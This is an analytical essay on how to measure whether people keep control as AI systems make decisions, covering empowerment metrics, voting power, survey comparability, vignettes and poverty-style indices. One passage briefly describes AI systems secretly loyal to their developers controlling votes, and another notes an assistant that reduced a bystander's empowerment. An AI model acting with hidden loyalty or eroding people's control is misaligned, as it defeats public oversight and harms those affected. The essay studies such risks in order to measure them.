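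For a one-off choice of flat that nobody revisits, the panel's POWER is the average value of the best flat available. If the flats' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n flats is worth n/(n + 1) on average. One flat gives 0.5, two give 0.67 and ten give 0.91. Losing one flat out of ten lowers the panel's POWER only from 0.91 to 0.90, but a shortlist of two lowers it to 0.67, a drop of about a quarter.

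However, this assumes the system picks the two flats at random. If it reliably includes the flat the panel would have liked best, the members do as well as they would with all ten. Empowerment would still fall to 1 bit, whether the shortlist was excellent or terrible, because it depends only on how many outcomes people can reach.

POWER depends heavily on which goals researchers include and how much weight they give each one. Turner and colleagues show that, with an extreme enough choice, even a dead end that an agent can never leave has the highest possible POWER. When the measure is applied to people, this choice is political, because someone has to decide whether a wish to live near one's mother counts as much as a wish for a balcony.

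Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also consider many possible goals, but they allow for human error. They estimate the probability C that a person would attain each goal if she pursued it, given how people actually behave, and combine the results:

individual power = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that two certain outcomes count for more than several unlikely ones. The suggested value is 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment.

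The difference appears when people make mistakes. If a panel member is nine times as likely to pick the flat she wants as any other particular flat on the list, then with two flats she picks the right one 90% of the time and has 0.70 bits of power. With eight, she picks it 56% of the time and has 1.34 bits. With fifty, she picks it only 16% of the time and has 0.27 bits, less than with two. An AI system that cut the list from fifty flats to two would therefore increase her power, but one that cut it to eight would increase it more. This matches ordinary experience more closely than the assumption that more options are always better.

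### Buttons without labels

Suppose a person faces eight unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. Her empowerment is 3 bits because she has eight possible outcomes to choose from. But if she wants a particular outcome and doesn't know which button produces it, she has only a one in eight chance of getting it on her first try. She could learn what the buttons do by trying them repeatedly, but she can't learn that way when the choice is about surgery or a pension.

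*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes this objection precise with an example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of two interfaces will work. One is a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them alone, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other interface lets her attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the switches over the interface that lets her attain her goals.

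The gap grows without limit as one adds switches. The same could happen in software. An app could offer forty settings for the colour, tone and layout of its recommendations but none that changed what it recommended, and an empowerment score could rise with every setting.

One response is to count only the parts of the future that an agent wants to control, as in versions of the measure described in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). That would exclude the useless switches, but someone must first decide what people want to control, and the original measure was attractive because it didn't require that decision.

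Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a measure can take account of people's goals and still not detect whether they achieve them. They define goal revelation as how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In one of their examples, an interface gives people whichever of two outcomes they want 90% of the time. A second interface has the same controls with the results swapped, so asking for one outcome produces the other. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both interfaces because the observer can work out the swap, but people using the second never get what they want.

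They conclude that only measures of whether people attain their goals can guarantee anything about the power people have. They offer one that a company could estimate from its logs. It compares p, how often people get what they were after, with q, how often they would by chance:

floor = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is a lower bound on goal revelation. With four goals and q at 25%, it is about 1.4 bits if people succeed 90% of the time, 0.4 bits if they succeed 60% of the time, and zero if they do no better than chance. But it is also 0.4 bits if they never succeed, because a success rate of zero is about as far from chance on this measure as a rate of 60%. A company should therefore publish p and q themselves, which are also easier to understand.

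The hard part is finding out what people wanted. Logs record requests, and a request may reflect what the system suggested. The list of goals also has to be complete, or the figures will leave out people who want something the designers didn't think of.

These option-based measures mostly describe one person at a time, and giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of simulated environments. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define any group's power by the goals its members could attain together. This version would be the most relevant to collective agency, but nobody could list the possible goals of a whole country or predict what millions of people would do to pursue each one.

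### What an institution would have to record

The voting rules are usually public, so anyone can calculate formal power in an afternoon. To estimate who really settles outcomes, the city would have to keep some further records of its housing panel:

- every vote, including those in which the panel was unanimous;
- which AI system and version each member used, and what it recommended;
- all the options that existed before anyone shortened the list, and who or what shortened it;
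- how long each member spent on each application;
- what happened afterwards, including appeals and decisions that officials never carried out.

Boudreaux lists three trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. The city could record these four things for every human seat, since a seat without them may only increase the number of humans counted.

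Votes alone are hard to interpret. A single vote can change the result only when the panel splits three against two. If members voted by tossing coins, this would happen in about 19 of the month's 30 applications. Each member would be on the winning side of such a split in 37.5% of all votes, which matches the Banzhaf index. If the panel actually split three against two in only four applications, the average member's vote was essential in 8% of cases. Several members may have stopped thinking for themselves, or most applications may be easy ones that sensible people agree about.

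Asking members to record a provisional vote before they see the recommendation would help distinguish the two. The city could then count the provisional votes and see how many results would have been different. If members changed 20 votes in a month but no result changed, the system would have influenced individuals without affecting what the panel decided. If four results changed, it would have settled four families' cases. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he uses AI, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him.

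Members who have to vote first will probably read the files more carefully, so the panel would look more independent during the test than in an ordinary month. The city could limit this effect by asking for provisional votes on only a few applications, chosen at random and announced at the last moment.

### Influence outside the rules

Even a complete set of records would miss a lot. Coleman warned that people's power under the rules isn't enough to predict what they will do. A widely respected chair may settle more cases than her one vote suggests. The mayor has no vote, but members who know that he can close the panel may avoid annoying him. Until the fifth year, the caseworkers could also sway decisions by what they put in the files, and no voting index would have included them.

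Counting the coalitions that could win a vote can overstate what people can do together. On a panel with three humans and two AI seats, for example, the humans have enough votes to beat the AI, but they may not coordinate. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, argue that a group has an ability only when its members would actually coordinate if each of them cared enough about the aim. The strangers in a restaurant could in theory team up to keep a new customer out, but it would be odd to say that this possibility gives them power over her. Three colleagues who meet every month probably pass this test, but ten thousand tenants who have never met, and who each suspect that the others won't turn up, probably don't, even if they have more than enough votes to win.

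A coalition must also hold together. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) require a ruling coalition to be strong enough to beat any challenger and to contain no smaller group that could break away and rule instead. The alliance of three humans could break up whenever they disagree, because the one who loses the internal vote could leave and win with the AI's two votes if the AI shares her view. A count of minimal coalitions doesn't reflect this risk, since it includes the all-human coalition however fragile it is.

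It can also be wrong to count an AI seat as a loss to AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes scenarios in which AI systems used across the economy, the military and government remain secretly loyal to their developers. If the company that supplies the housing system could decide how it votes, the company would control the two AI seats. The power of 0.75 in the table would then measure how much control had passed from a public panel to a few unelected people. Tenants would have lost as much either way, but they would need a different remedy, because the company could still control the votes if the city replaced the system with a better one from the same supplier.

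Interviews and surveys of political efficacy can reveal some of this informal influence, since people often know whom they need to avoid upsetting. The city could also ask the panel members whose objection would make them reconsider an application. If they named the chair, a caseworker and the mayor's office, the city would know which people to add to its model. It would also learn that the AI system has influence the formal rules don't show if most members named it.

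## Making answers comparable across countries and over time

Interviews and surveys can track control only if people mean the same thing by the same answer, and often they don't. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote an example from Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than other Indians but report by far the most illness, and Americans report even more. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Anyone who relied on these answers would conclude that Bihar had the best health of the three.

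Answers about control could mislead in the same way. This may be why people in the richest and poorest countries in UNDP's survey reported almost the same amount of control over their lives. Standards can also differ within a country. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health* found that better-educated older Indonesians seemed to expect more of their health, so their own ratings understated their advantage. (An earlier Indonesian study found the opposite.)

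*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most respondents treat the steps on a scale as equal or nearly equal. Departures from this had little to do with respondents' social characteristics, so the resulting errors mostly average out. But two people who both treat the steps as equal can still disagree about where "some control" begins.

### Three levels of invariance

To test for measurement invariance, researchers use a model of how people answer each statement in a scale:

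answer = intercept + loading × underlying level + error

The underlying level is how much a person has of what the statements are meant to measure, such as perceived control. The loading is how much the answer rises when that level rises by one step, and the intercept is the answer people would give at level zero. Suppose a statement has a loading of 1 in two countries, but an intercept of 2 in the first and 3 in the second. A person with an underlying level of 4 will then answer 6 in the first country and 7 in the second.

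| Level of invariance | What is the same in each group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: the same statements belong together | Whether people have a similar concept in mind, but not their scores |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | How strongly the concept goes with other things, such as income |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | Average scores |

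When people choose from a few ordered answers, such as "some influence" and "a lot of influence", researchers compare the thresholds between answers instead of intercepts. The same tests work for comparing years as for comparing countries, so a claim that perceived control fell between 2026 and 2036 requires scalar invariance over time.

The tests compare statements with one another, so they can miss a shift that affects all of them equally. If people in 2036 rated every statement roughly one point higher than people with the same control did in 2026, the ratings would still be consistent with one another. The scale could pass the tests, and researchers would mistake people's lower standard for a gain in control.

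### How empowerment scales have done

Yount, Quisumbing and colleagues (2026), in *Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, tested a questionnaire they had designed for national statistical offices. In late 2022, interviewers surveyed about 800 women and 800 men in each of Bangladesh, Malawi and Nepal. The questionnaire's 13 sets of questions cover topics such as credit, control over income and confidence in taking part in community organisations.

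Nine of the 13 sets had the same structure for women and men, and nine had the same structure across the three countries. Only one set, on attitudes to sexual harassment, reached scalar invariance between women and men, and none reached it between countries. The four sets on collective agency did no better than configural invariance across countries. These results don't justify ranking the three countries by their average scores. Meanwhile, according to IFPRI's *What is WEMNS?*, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Tanzania have already put the questionnaire into their national agricultural surveys. (IFPRI is the International Food Policy Research Institute, which helped develop it.)

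An earlier analysis used item response theory, which models the chance of each answer instead of its average. Yount, Cheong and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement Properties of the Project-Level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, examined the agency questions in this index, known as pro-WEAI, among women in two development projects, one in Bangladesh and one in Burkina Faso. For questions with two possible answers, the model is:

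P(empowered answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the woman's underlying agency and b is the question's difficulty, the level of agency at which half of women give the empowered answer. The discrimination a is how sharply the question separates women above that level from women below it. A question works the same way in both countries if a and b are the same in both.

Only four questions passed, all about whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in situations such as when she argues with him. Two of them worked slightly differently in the two countries, but this changed the difference between the average scores by only 0.06, which the researchers considered negligible.

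The other sets of questions failed before the researchers could compare countries. Answers to many of the questions were more closely related than a shared link to agency could explain, possibly because women heard long grids of similar questions and repeated their answers. Four questions about autonomy over income, which draw on the same theory as the Relative Autonomy Index, fitted together in Bangladesh but not in Burkina Faso. The researchers could not analyse the questions about collective agency because too few women reported belonging to a group. A survey that asked only members of organisations about their influence over AI would probably have the same problem.

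Yount and colleagues warn that even the four successful questions may track change poorly, because they measured agency precisely only near the average. Early losses of agency to AI may occur near the top of the scale, where these questions are less precise. If most people can take back nearly all their decisions in 2026, a survey needs some demanding questions to detect the first losses, such as whether people could take those decisions back within a day and at no cost.

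Yount and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which questions about household decisions were comparable across several East African countries and over time. Grubbs and colleagues tested a scale of psychological needs in 32 countries, and it also did better than most empowerment scales. But at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Measuring Women's Empowerment* (2021), Yount noted that few studies of agency over sexual and reproductive health had checked whether women give the same answers when asked again, or had repeated tests across cultures.

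### Rating fictional people

Anchoring vignettes help make answers comparable by measuring people's standards directly. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same answers to rate five fictional people, none of whom has clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

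Since Moses's situation is the same for everyone, different ratings of him should reflect different standards. Suppose one respondent answers "some say" for both herself and Moses, and another answers "little say" for herself and "no say at all" for Moses. The first respondent gave herself the higher rating, but only the second thinks she has more say than Moses.

The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with her position among the fictional people. She scores 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between him and the next person up, and so on. With five fictional people, there are 11 possible positions.

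In the 2002 survey, 430 people in two Chinese provinces reported more say than 551 people in three Mexican states, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades and Chinese citizens had no way of doing so. The correction reversed the result. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses, and in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and education, China went from 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico to 0.36 below. The uncorrected answers were misleading because Chinese respondents had a lower threshold for describing their say as "some".

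King and colleagues also checked the method against an objective test, an eye chart. People in China and Slovakia rated their own eyesight about the same, but the chart showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. The answers corrected with vignettes showed the same difference.

A vignette about AI could read:

> Lena's city uses an AI system to decide who gets public housing. She and her neighbours think it treats large families unfairly. They collected 2,000 signatures, and the council held a hearing. The council changed one rule but kept the system, because the city no longer has the staff to process applications without it.

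The interviewer would first ask, "How much say do you and your neighbours have in how your city uses AI to make decisions?" and then ask the same about Lena and her neighbours. The vignette is factual, without words like "powerless" that would suggest an answer. It belongs somewhere in the middle of a set. In a version where Lena and her neighbours have more say, the council would withdraw the system, and in one where they have less, the council would have no way of receiving complaints.

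Suppose a resident answers "some say" for herself in both 2026 and 2036, but her answer for Lena changes from "little say" to "some say." She has gone from having more say than Lena to having the same.

### Two assumptions, and how often they fail

This conclusion depends on response consistency, which means the resident judges herself and Lena by the same standard. She might not if, for example, she feels inferior to Lena and demands more of herself before claiming "a lot of say". It also depends on vignette equivalence, which means everyone understands Lena's situation the same way. King and colleagues learned how easily this can fail when they considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would contemplate running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill.

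*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) tested both assumptions on widely used health vignettes, using responses from more than 52,000 people in ten countries and another 4,528 in an American survey of older people. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but people in different countries and social classes often seemed to see different levels of health in the same vignette. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covered older adults in eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, so vignettes may be safer for tracking one country over time than for ranking several.

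Vignettes also take time to read. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead of text. Pictures may suit questions about health better than questions about city politics.

For AI, equivalence over time is the greater worry. A reader in 2026 may see the end of Lena's story as a loss because the city can't go back. A reader in 2046 who has never heard of people processing applications by hand may find it as normal as a city depending on electricity. There is also no objective test, like an eye chart for vision, to check answers against. The correction for China and Mexico was convincing partly because everyone already knew the right answer, which nobody will know for AI.

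### When people get used to having less

People who lose control slowly have time to adjust. They can come to want less control, as when a patient no longer wants to choose her own treatment. They can also lower their standard for what counts as control, as when a patient still wants to choose but now describes picking between two options as "a lot of choice".

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't notice its wishes changing. Sen used adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. In one of his examples, a 1944 survey near Calcutta, nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health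 as bad or indifferent, though the widows were probably worse off.

Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. They then began to protest. Their discontent rose along with their agency, so a satisfaction survey would have wrongly suggested that their agency had fallen.

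People can stop wanting to do something themselves without feeling they have lost anything. Few resent having given up long division, for example. One way to tell whether people miss a choice they no longer ask for is to offer it again. A hospital could offer randomly chosen patients a consultation without AI, at no extra cost or delay. If patients who had shown no interest tried it and asked to keep it, their earlier lack of interest probably came from not having the option. If they tried it and went back to the AI, their lack of interest was probably real.

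Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what people mean by their answers. It can help explain why people with serious chronic illnesses often rate their quality of life surprisingly high. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three forms: people change the standard they use to choose a score, the importance they give to different parts of life, or their idea of what the question is about. With AI, people might come to think "being in control" means knowing how to phrase a request.

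A simple model shows how a generation raised with AI could report steady control while its options shrink. Suppose people judge themselves by what they consider normal, and answer on a ten-point scale:

answer = 6 + decisions they could take back − number they consider normal

Out of ten important decisions, people could take back eight in 2026 but only four in 2051.

| Respondent | Decisions she could take back | Number she considers normal | Answer |
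|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 in 2026 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Aged 25 in 2051 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Aged 50 in 2051, still using the standard of her youth | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Aged 50 in 2051, using the standard of people around her | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A survey of 25-year-olds would show no change, even though half the options were gone. A survey of all adults might show a fall at first. But if the options stayed at four, the average would climb back to 6 as people who remembered 2026 died, and people would seem to be regaining control.

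### Designs for slow change

Asking people which of ten named decisions they could take back would avoid much of this problem, because the answers in the model would fall from eight to four. But people can misjudge what they could do, and the ten decisions will matter less as life changes, so a long-running survey needs several safeguards.

**Following the same people.** At the National Academies workshop, the sociologist Sonalde Desai argued that relying on one-off surveys makes empowerment look like a fixed trait. A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show who lost control and what happened in their lives beforehand. It also measures change more precisely. In the earlier example of a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.3, the difference between the averages of two separate samples of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.10. If the same 1,000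 people answer both times and their answers correlate at 0.6, the standard error is about 0.065.

But a panel will also miss the loss in a 50-year-old who has adopted the standard of the people around her. People with the least control may be the most likely to drop out, and repeated questions about AI may make those who stay notice it more than people outside the panel do. Simulated respondents would not fill the gaps, since *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found almost no relationship between simulated answers and real individuals' attitudes within countries. A panel that began in 2026 would also need new young members every few years, or it would never include the generation raised with AI.

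Survey questions should keep the same wording over time, because adding a "not sure" option or changing a definition can shift answers more than several years of real change. Researchers who have to update a question should, at least once, ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one to measure the difference. Even when the wording stays the same, its meaning can change. "AI" meant something different to most people in 2016 than it does in 2026, so it is safer to describe what a system does.

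**Retrospective ratings.** Suppose a woman rates her control at 6 in 2026 and again in 2031. The interviewer then asks how she would now rate the control she had in 2026, and she answers 8. By her current standard she has lost two points, but her original ratings don't show the loss because her standard changed between them.

The main weakness of retrospective questions is that they rely on memory. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed in 1984 that students who had taken an ineffective study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Someone who believes AI is taking over might likewise remember having more control than they did. Retrospective questions also can't detect a loss that happened before the respondent was born.

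Vignettes can help check whether people's standards have shifted without relying on their memory. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes asking the same people to rate identical vignettes at two times. If the average rating changes, their standard has probably shifted. If individual ratings change but the average doesn't, the vignettes are unreliable. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, patients' ratings of vignettes changed little over time, which suggests that their direct reports of whether their health had changed were fairly trustworthy.

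**An early baseline.** Vignettes are more urgent than most of the other questions because researchers in 2046 won't be able to find out what people in 2026 would have thought of a vignette character like Lena. They need not be expensive, because King and colleagues' statistical model works even if each respondent rates only one of four vignettes, which adds a single question to the interview.

It is already late to collect a baseline for some kinds of work. A baseline for programmers, for example, would now describe people who have used AI for years. But a city that hasn't yet bought an AI housing system can still interview its panel before it does.

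### Whose idea of control

Researchers who correct people's answers may be accused of replacing respondents' values with their own. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, argue that no measure of empowerment can avoid value judgments. They imagine a newly married Nepalese woman who wants to finish university and get a job but worries about having too little time for a child. Her husband suggests that she give up her studies and stay at home. More data would not settle whether doing so would disempower her, because she would depend on his income, or empower her, because she would no longer have to juggle study and childcare.

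The same disagreement arises when an AI system takes over someone's finances. A researcher who values self-reliance will see this as dependence, while one who thinks everyone relies on others will see it as support.

The objection is strongest against claims about adaptive preferences, because making them means telling contented people that their contentment doesn't count. Gram and colleagues cite an experiment in which American students read about a devout Christian man who felt homosexual impulses. Conservatives tended to say that his faith reflected his "true self", while liberals tended to say that his impulses did. Similarly, researchers who decide which wishes AI has distorted could easily find distortion mainly in wishes they don't share.

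Leaving everything to respondents is also a value judgment. It would count Nussbaum's women as well off before they began to protest. Gram and colleagues recommend that researchers state their assumptions, choose one main measure, and use the alternatives to test how much the result depends on that choice. For AI, the main measure might be whether people could take a decision back, and the alternatives might be satisfaction and the share of decisions people make themselves.

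Vignettes also reflect their writers' values. King and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the concept their vignettes define, which in this case was say through elections. Someone who gets things done through a cousin at the ministry might have plenty of say of another kind. Lena's vignette is similarly based on the assumption that a petition and a hearing are the right way to influence a city. As a safeguard, people who welcome AI in government and people who oppose it could write separate sets of vignettes. If both sets showed the same trend, the writers' values would matter little, but if the trends differed, the researchers should publish both.

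## Combining individual scores into a population measure

Once answers are comparable, researchers still have to combine them, and their method can change the result as much as the answers do. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of people cannot take back decisions AI makes about their work, 30% about their money and 30% about their health care. The same 30% of people might have lost control of all three, or 90% might have lost control of one each. Those are different situations, but the three percentages don't show which one a country is in. Development economists faced this problem when measuring poverty, and the best-known indexes of women's empowerment are now based on their solution.

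### Counting what people lack

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method with two kinds of cutoff. An adequacy cutoff for each indicator sets how much counts as enough. Another cutoff sets how many shortfalls someone must have before researchers count her as poor. Simpler rules tend to misclassify people. Counting anyone with a single shortfall makes nearly everyone poor when the list of indicators is long, while requiring a shortfall in every indicator leaves out a destitute woman who is in good health.

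Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013), in *The Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, used this method to build an index (WEAI) for a US government farming programme, and tried it out in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda. It has ten indicators in five domains: farming decisions, resources, income, leadership and time. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, then adapted it to measure whether a particular project empowers women. Their version had 12 equally weighted indicators, and these are some of the adequacy cutoffs:

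- Autonomy over income: a score of at least 1 on the Relative Autonomy Index.
- Workload: less than 10.5 hours a day, counting half of any time spent minding children while doing something else.
- Farming decisions: for every activity she takes part in, the woman decides alone, has some input into a joint decision, or feels she could decide if she wanted to.
- Group membership: active membership of at least one group.

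The cutoff for farming decisions would work well for decisions delegated to AI. A woman counts as adequate if she could make a decision herself but prefers to leave it to someone else, so delegation that she welcomes and can revoke doesn't lower her score.

The calculation then has five steps:

1. Give each person a 1 for every indicator in which she falls short and a 0 for the rest.
2. Multiply these by the indicators' weights, which add up to 1, and sum them to get her inadequacy score.
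3. Count her as disempowered if her score reaches the disempowerment cutoff.
4. Calculate the headcount H, the share of people who are disempowered, and the intensity A, the average score among those people.
5. Multiply the two: M0 = H × A.

In the projects that Malapit and colleagues analysed, 84% of women were disempowered and fell short in 51% of the indicators on average, so M0 was 0.84 × 0.51, or 0.43. For men it was 0.24. M0 also equals the number of shortfalls among disempowered people divided by the maximum number the whole population could have. Researchers can therefore break it down by indicator, region or age group to see where the disempowerment comes from.

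### When the headcount improves and nothing else does

Suppose a survey about AI covers five areas of life, each with a weight of 0.2: work, money, health care, housing and dealings with government. People fall short in an area if AI makes important decisions there and they could not take those decisions back within a month. The disempowerment cutoff is 0.4, so anyone who falls short in at least two areas counts as disempowered.

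| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0 | 0 |
| Bea | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carlos | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dina | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Emil | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Headcount H | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Intensity A | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| M0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Between the surveys, Carlos regained control of one area and Dina lost control of her last two. A government could truthfully announce that disempowerment had fallen from 60% to 40%. But M0 stayed at 0.4, because the people still disempowered had now lost control of every area.

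Even M0 understates the loss here. The number of lost areas rose from 11 to 12, but Carlos's remaining loss dropped out of the calculation when he fell below the cutoff. The result also depends on how the cutoff is defined. Alkire and Foster count people whose score is at least the cutoff, while IFPRI, in the current version of pro-WEAI, counts only those above it. Under IFPRI's rule, Carlos would not count in either survey, H would stay at 0.4, and M0 would rise from 0.32 to 0.4, so the same five people would show a clear deterioration.

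The cutoff causes a more serious problem for measuring gradual disempowerment. If everyone in a country lost control of one area out of five, everyone would score 0.2 and M0 would still be zero. This already happens on a smaller scale in pro-WEAI. About 64% of the men in Malapit and colleagues' data belonged to no group, but only 49% both belonged to no group and counted as disempowered. For the other 15%, belonging to no group did not affect the index.

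Ignoring such people makes sense if the aim is to direct help to those who lack the most, but an early warning has to detect small losses among people who still have plenty of control. A survey about AI should therefore also publish M0 with a cutoff of one area. In the example, that version of M0 would have risen from 0.44 to 0.48.

M0 also doesn't reflect how far people fall below an adequacy cutoff. Someone who needs two months to take a decision back counts the same as someone who needs ten years. Another version of Alkire and Foster's measure accounts for this by multiplying M0 by the average size of the gap. If the cutoff is being able to take back 80% of decisions in an area, someone who can take back 60% has a gap of a quarter of the cutoff, and someone who can take back 20% has a gap of three quarters. This version requires real quantities, whereas M0 also works with answers that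 researchers can only rank, such as "some say" and "a lot of say".

### Comparing people in the same household

A tenth of the pro-WEAI score comes from comparing women with men. A household has gender parity if the woman is empowered or scores at least as high as the man. The Gender Parity Index (GPI) combines the share of households without parity with the average gap in those households, which is how far the woman's score falls short of the man's as a percentage of his:

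GPI = 1 − share without parity × average gap

pro-WEAI = 0.9 × (1 − M0) + 0.1 × GPI

In Malapit and colleagues' data, 70% of households lacked parity and the average gap was 33%, which gives a GPI of 0.77. The overall score was 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.77, or 0.59.

A household can have parity even when both people have very little power. About 30% of households had parity, but the woman was empowered in only about 16%. In nearly half of the households with parity, she was disempowered and the man was no better off. If every man in the sample had fallen to his partner's level, the overall score would have risen from 0.59 to 0.61 without any woman gaining power.

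An index for AI could pair employees with their managers in the same way. This would show whether AI was shifting control up the hierarchy, which an average across all staff could hide. But the gap between employees and managers would also close if managers lost control to the same system, so publishing the gap separately would be safer than adding it to the total.

### Whether one strength can make up for a loss

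Suppose that when an AI system makes a bad decision, people notice it 90% of the time, know what should have happened 90% of the time, and get the decision changed 10% of the time.

| Way of combining 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | 0.43 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.08 |

With an arithmetic mean, a high score in one area can fully offset a low score in another. If the scores in three areas are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising a 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 0.03 to the mean, and so does raising the 0.1 to 0.2. The same changes add about 0.015 and 0.11 to the geometric mean, so improving the weakest area raises it most. UNDP switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 partly for this reason. However, a geometric mean needs scores with a meaningful zero, which most survey scales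 lack, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

The right choice depends on how the parts work together. To correct a bad decision, people have to notice it, know what would be better and get it changed. If these three abilities are independent, the chance of correcting the decision is the product of their scores, 8%, and the average of 0.63 is badly misleading. Chin and colleagues' four requirements for control are similar, since failing any one of them is enough to lose control. But when people have several ways to reach the same end, such as a complaint, a court case or another supplier, one that works well can make up for two that don't.

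More agency in one area of life sometimes makes up for less in another. A retired teacher might gladly leave her investments to an AI system and spend the time she saves running the residents' association. With an arithmetic mean, her gain would offset her loss, but the same would happen for a patient whose employer gave him more say over his shifts while his hospital took away his say over his treatment. Under Alkire and Foster's method, a gain in an area where someone already has enough agency never cancels a shortfall elsewhere. The method still allows a few shortfalls, up to the cutoff, whether or not people chose them.

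### Who sets the weights

Seymour, Faas and colleagues (2023) call weighting a "key normative choice" in *A Multi-Country Validation and Sensitivity Analysis*. Only one of the revised pro-WEAI's ten indicators, group membership, measures collective agency. The indicators are weighted equally, so it makes up a tenth of the score. Weighting the three kinds of agency (intrinsic, instrumental and collective) equally would have raised that to a third, which Seymour and colleagues thought too much for one indicator. But a tenth seems too little for a measure of whether humans together are keeping control.

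One way to avoid the argument over weights is to calculate them from the data. Seymour and colleagues tried giving less weight to indicators that are strongly correlated with the others. The projects' effects on women's and men's own empowerment hardly changed, but their effects on gender parity were no longer statistically significant. Such weights also depend on the sample, so they can differ between countries and years. They could understate the effects of AI. If people began losing control of their work, money and health care together because one assistant handled all three, those indicators would become more strongly correlated and so get less weight.

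Researchers should accept that weights are value judgments. Alkire and Foster quote Foster and Sen's view that weights should "remain open to criticism and chastisement". That requires publishing the weights, but not holding a referendum on them. Researchers can also calculate how much disagreement about the weights affects the result. If every indicator falls, their weighted average falls under any set of positive weights, so researchers can report the direction of change without agreeing on the weights. If some indicators rise and others fall, researchers can publish the range of results that people with different values would get.

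Rankings of groups have been far more stable across versions of an index than the share of people who count as empowered. Malapit and colleagues ranked the women and the men in five projects, and the order was the same whether people had to be adequate in five or nine of the twelve indicators to count as empowered. Weighting the three kinds of agency equally changed some positions, but the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the original. By contrast, when Seymour and colleagues applied different versions of the index to data from six projects, 57% of women counted as empowered under an abbreviated WEAI with six indicators and easier cutoffs, but 23% did under the revised pro-WEAI.

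The share of decisions a person keeps depends on how the measure weights them by their stakes. Suppose someone leaves 99 routine choices a year to an AI system but chooses her own mortgage. If every decision counts equally, she has kept 1% of them. If the mortgage counts 200 times as much as a routine choice, she has kept 200 / 299, or 67%. If it counts 50 times as much, she has kept 34%. There is no neutral way to choose between 200 and 50.

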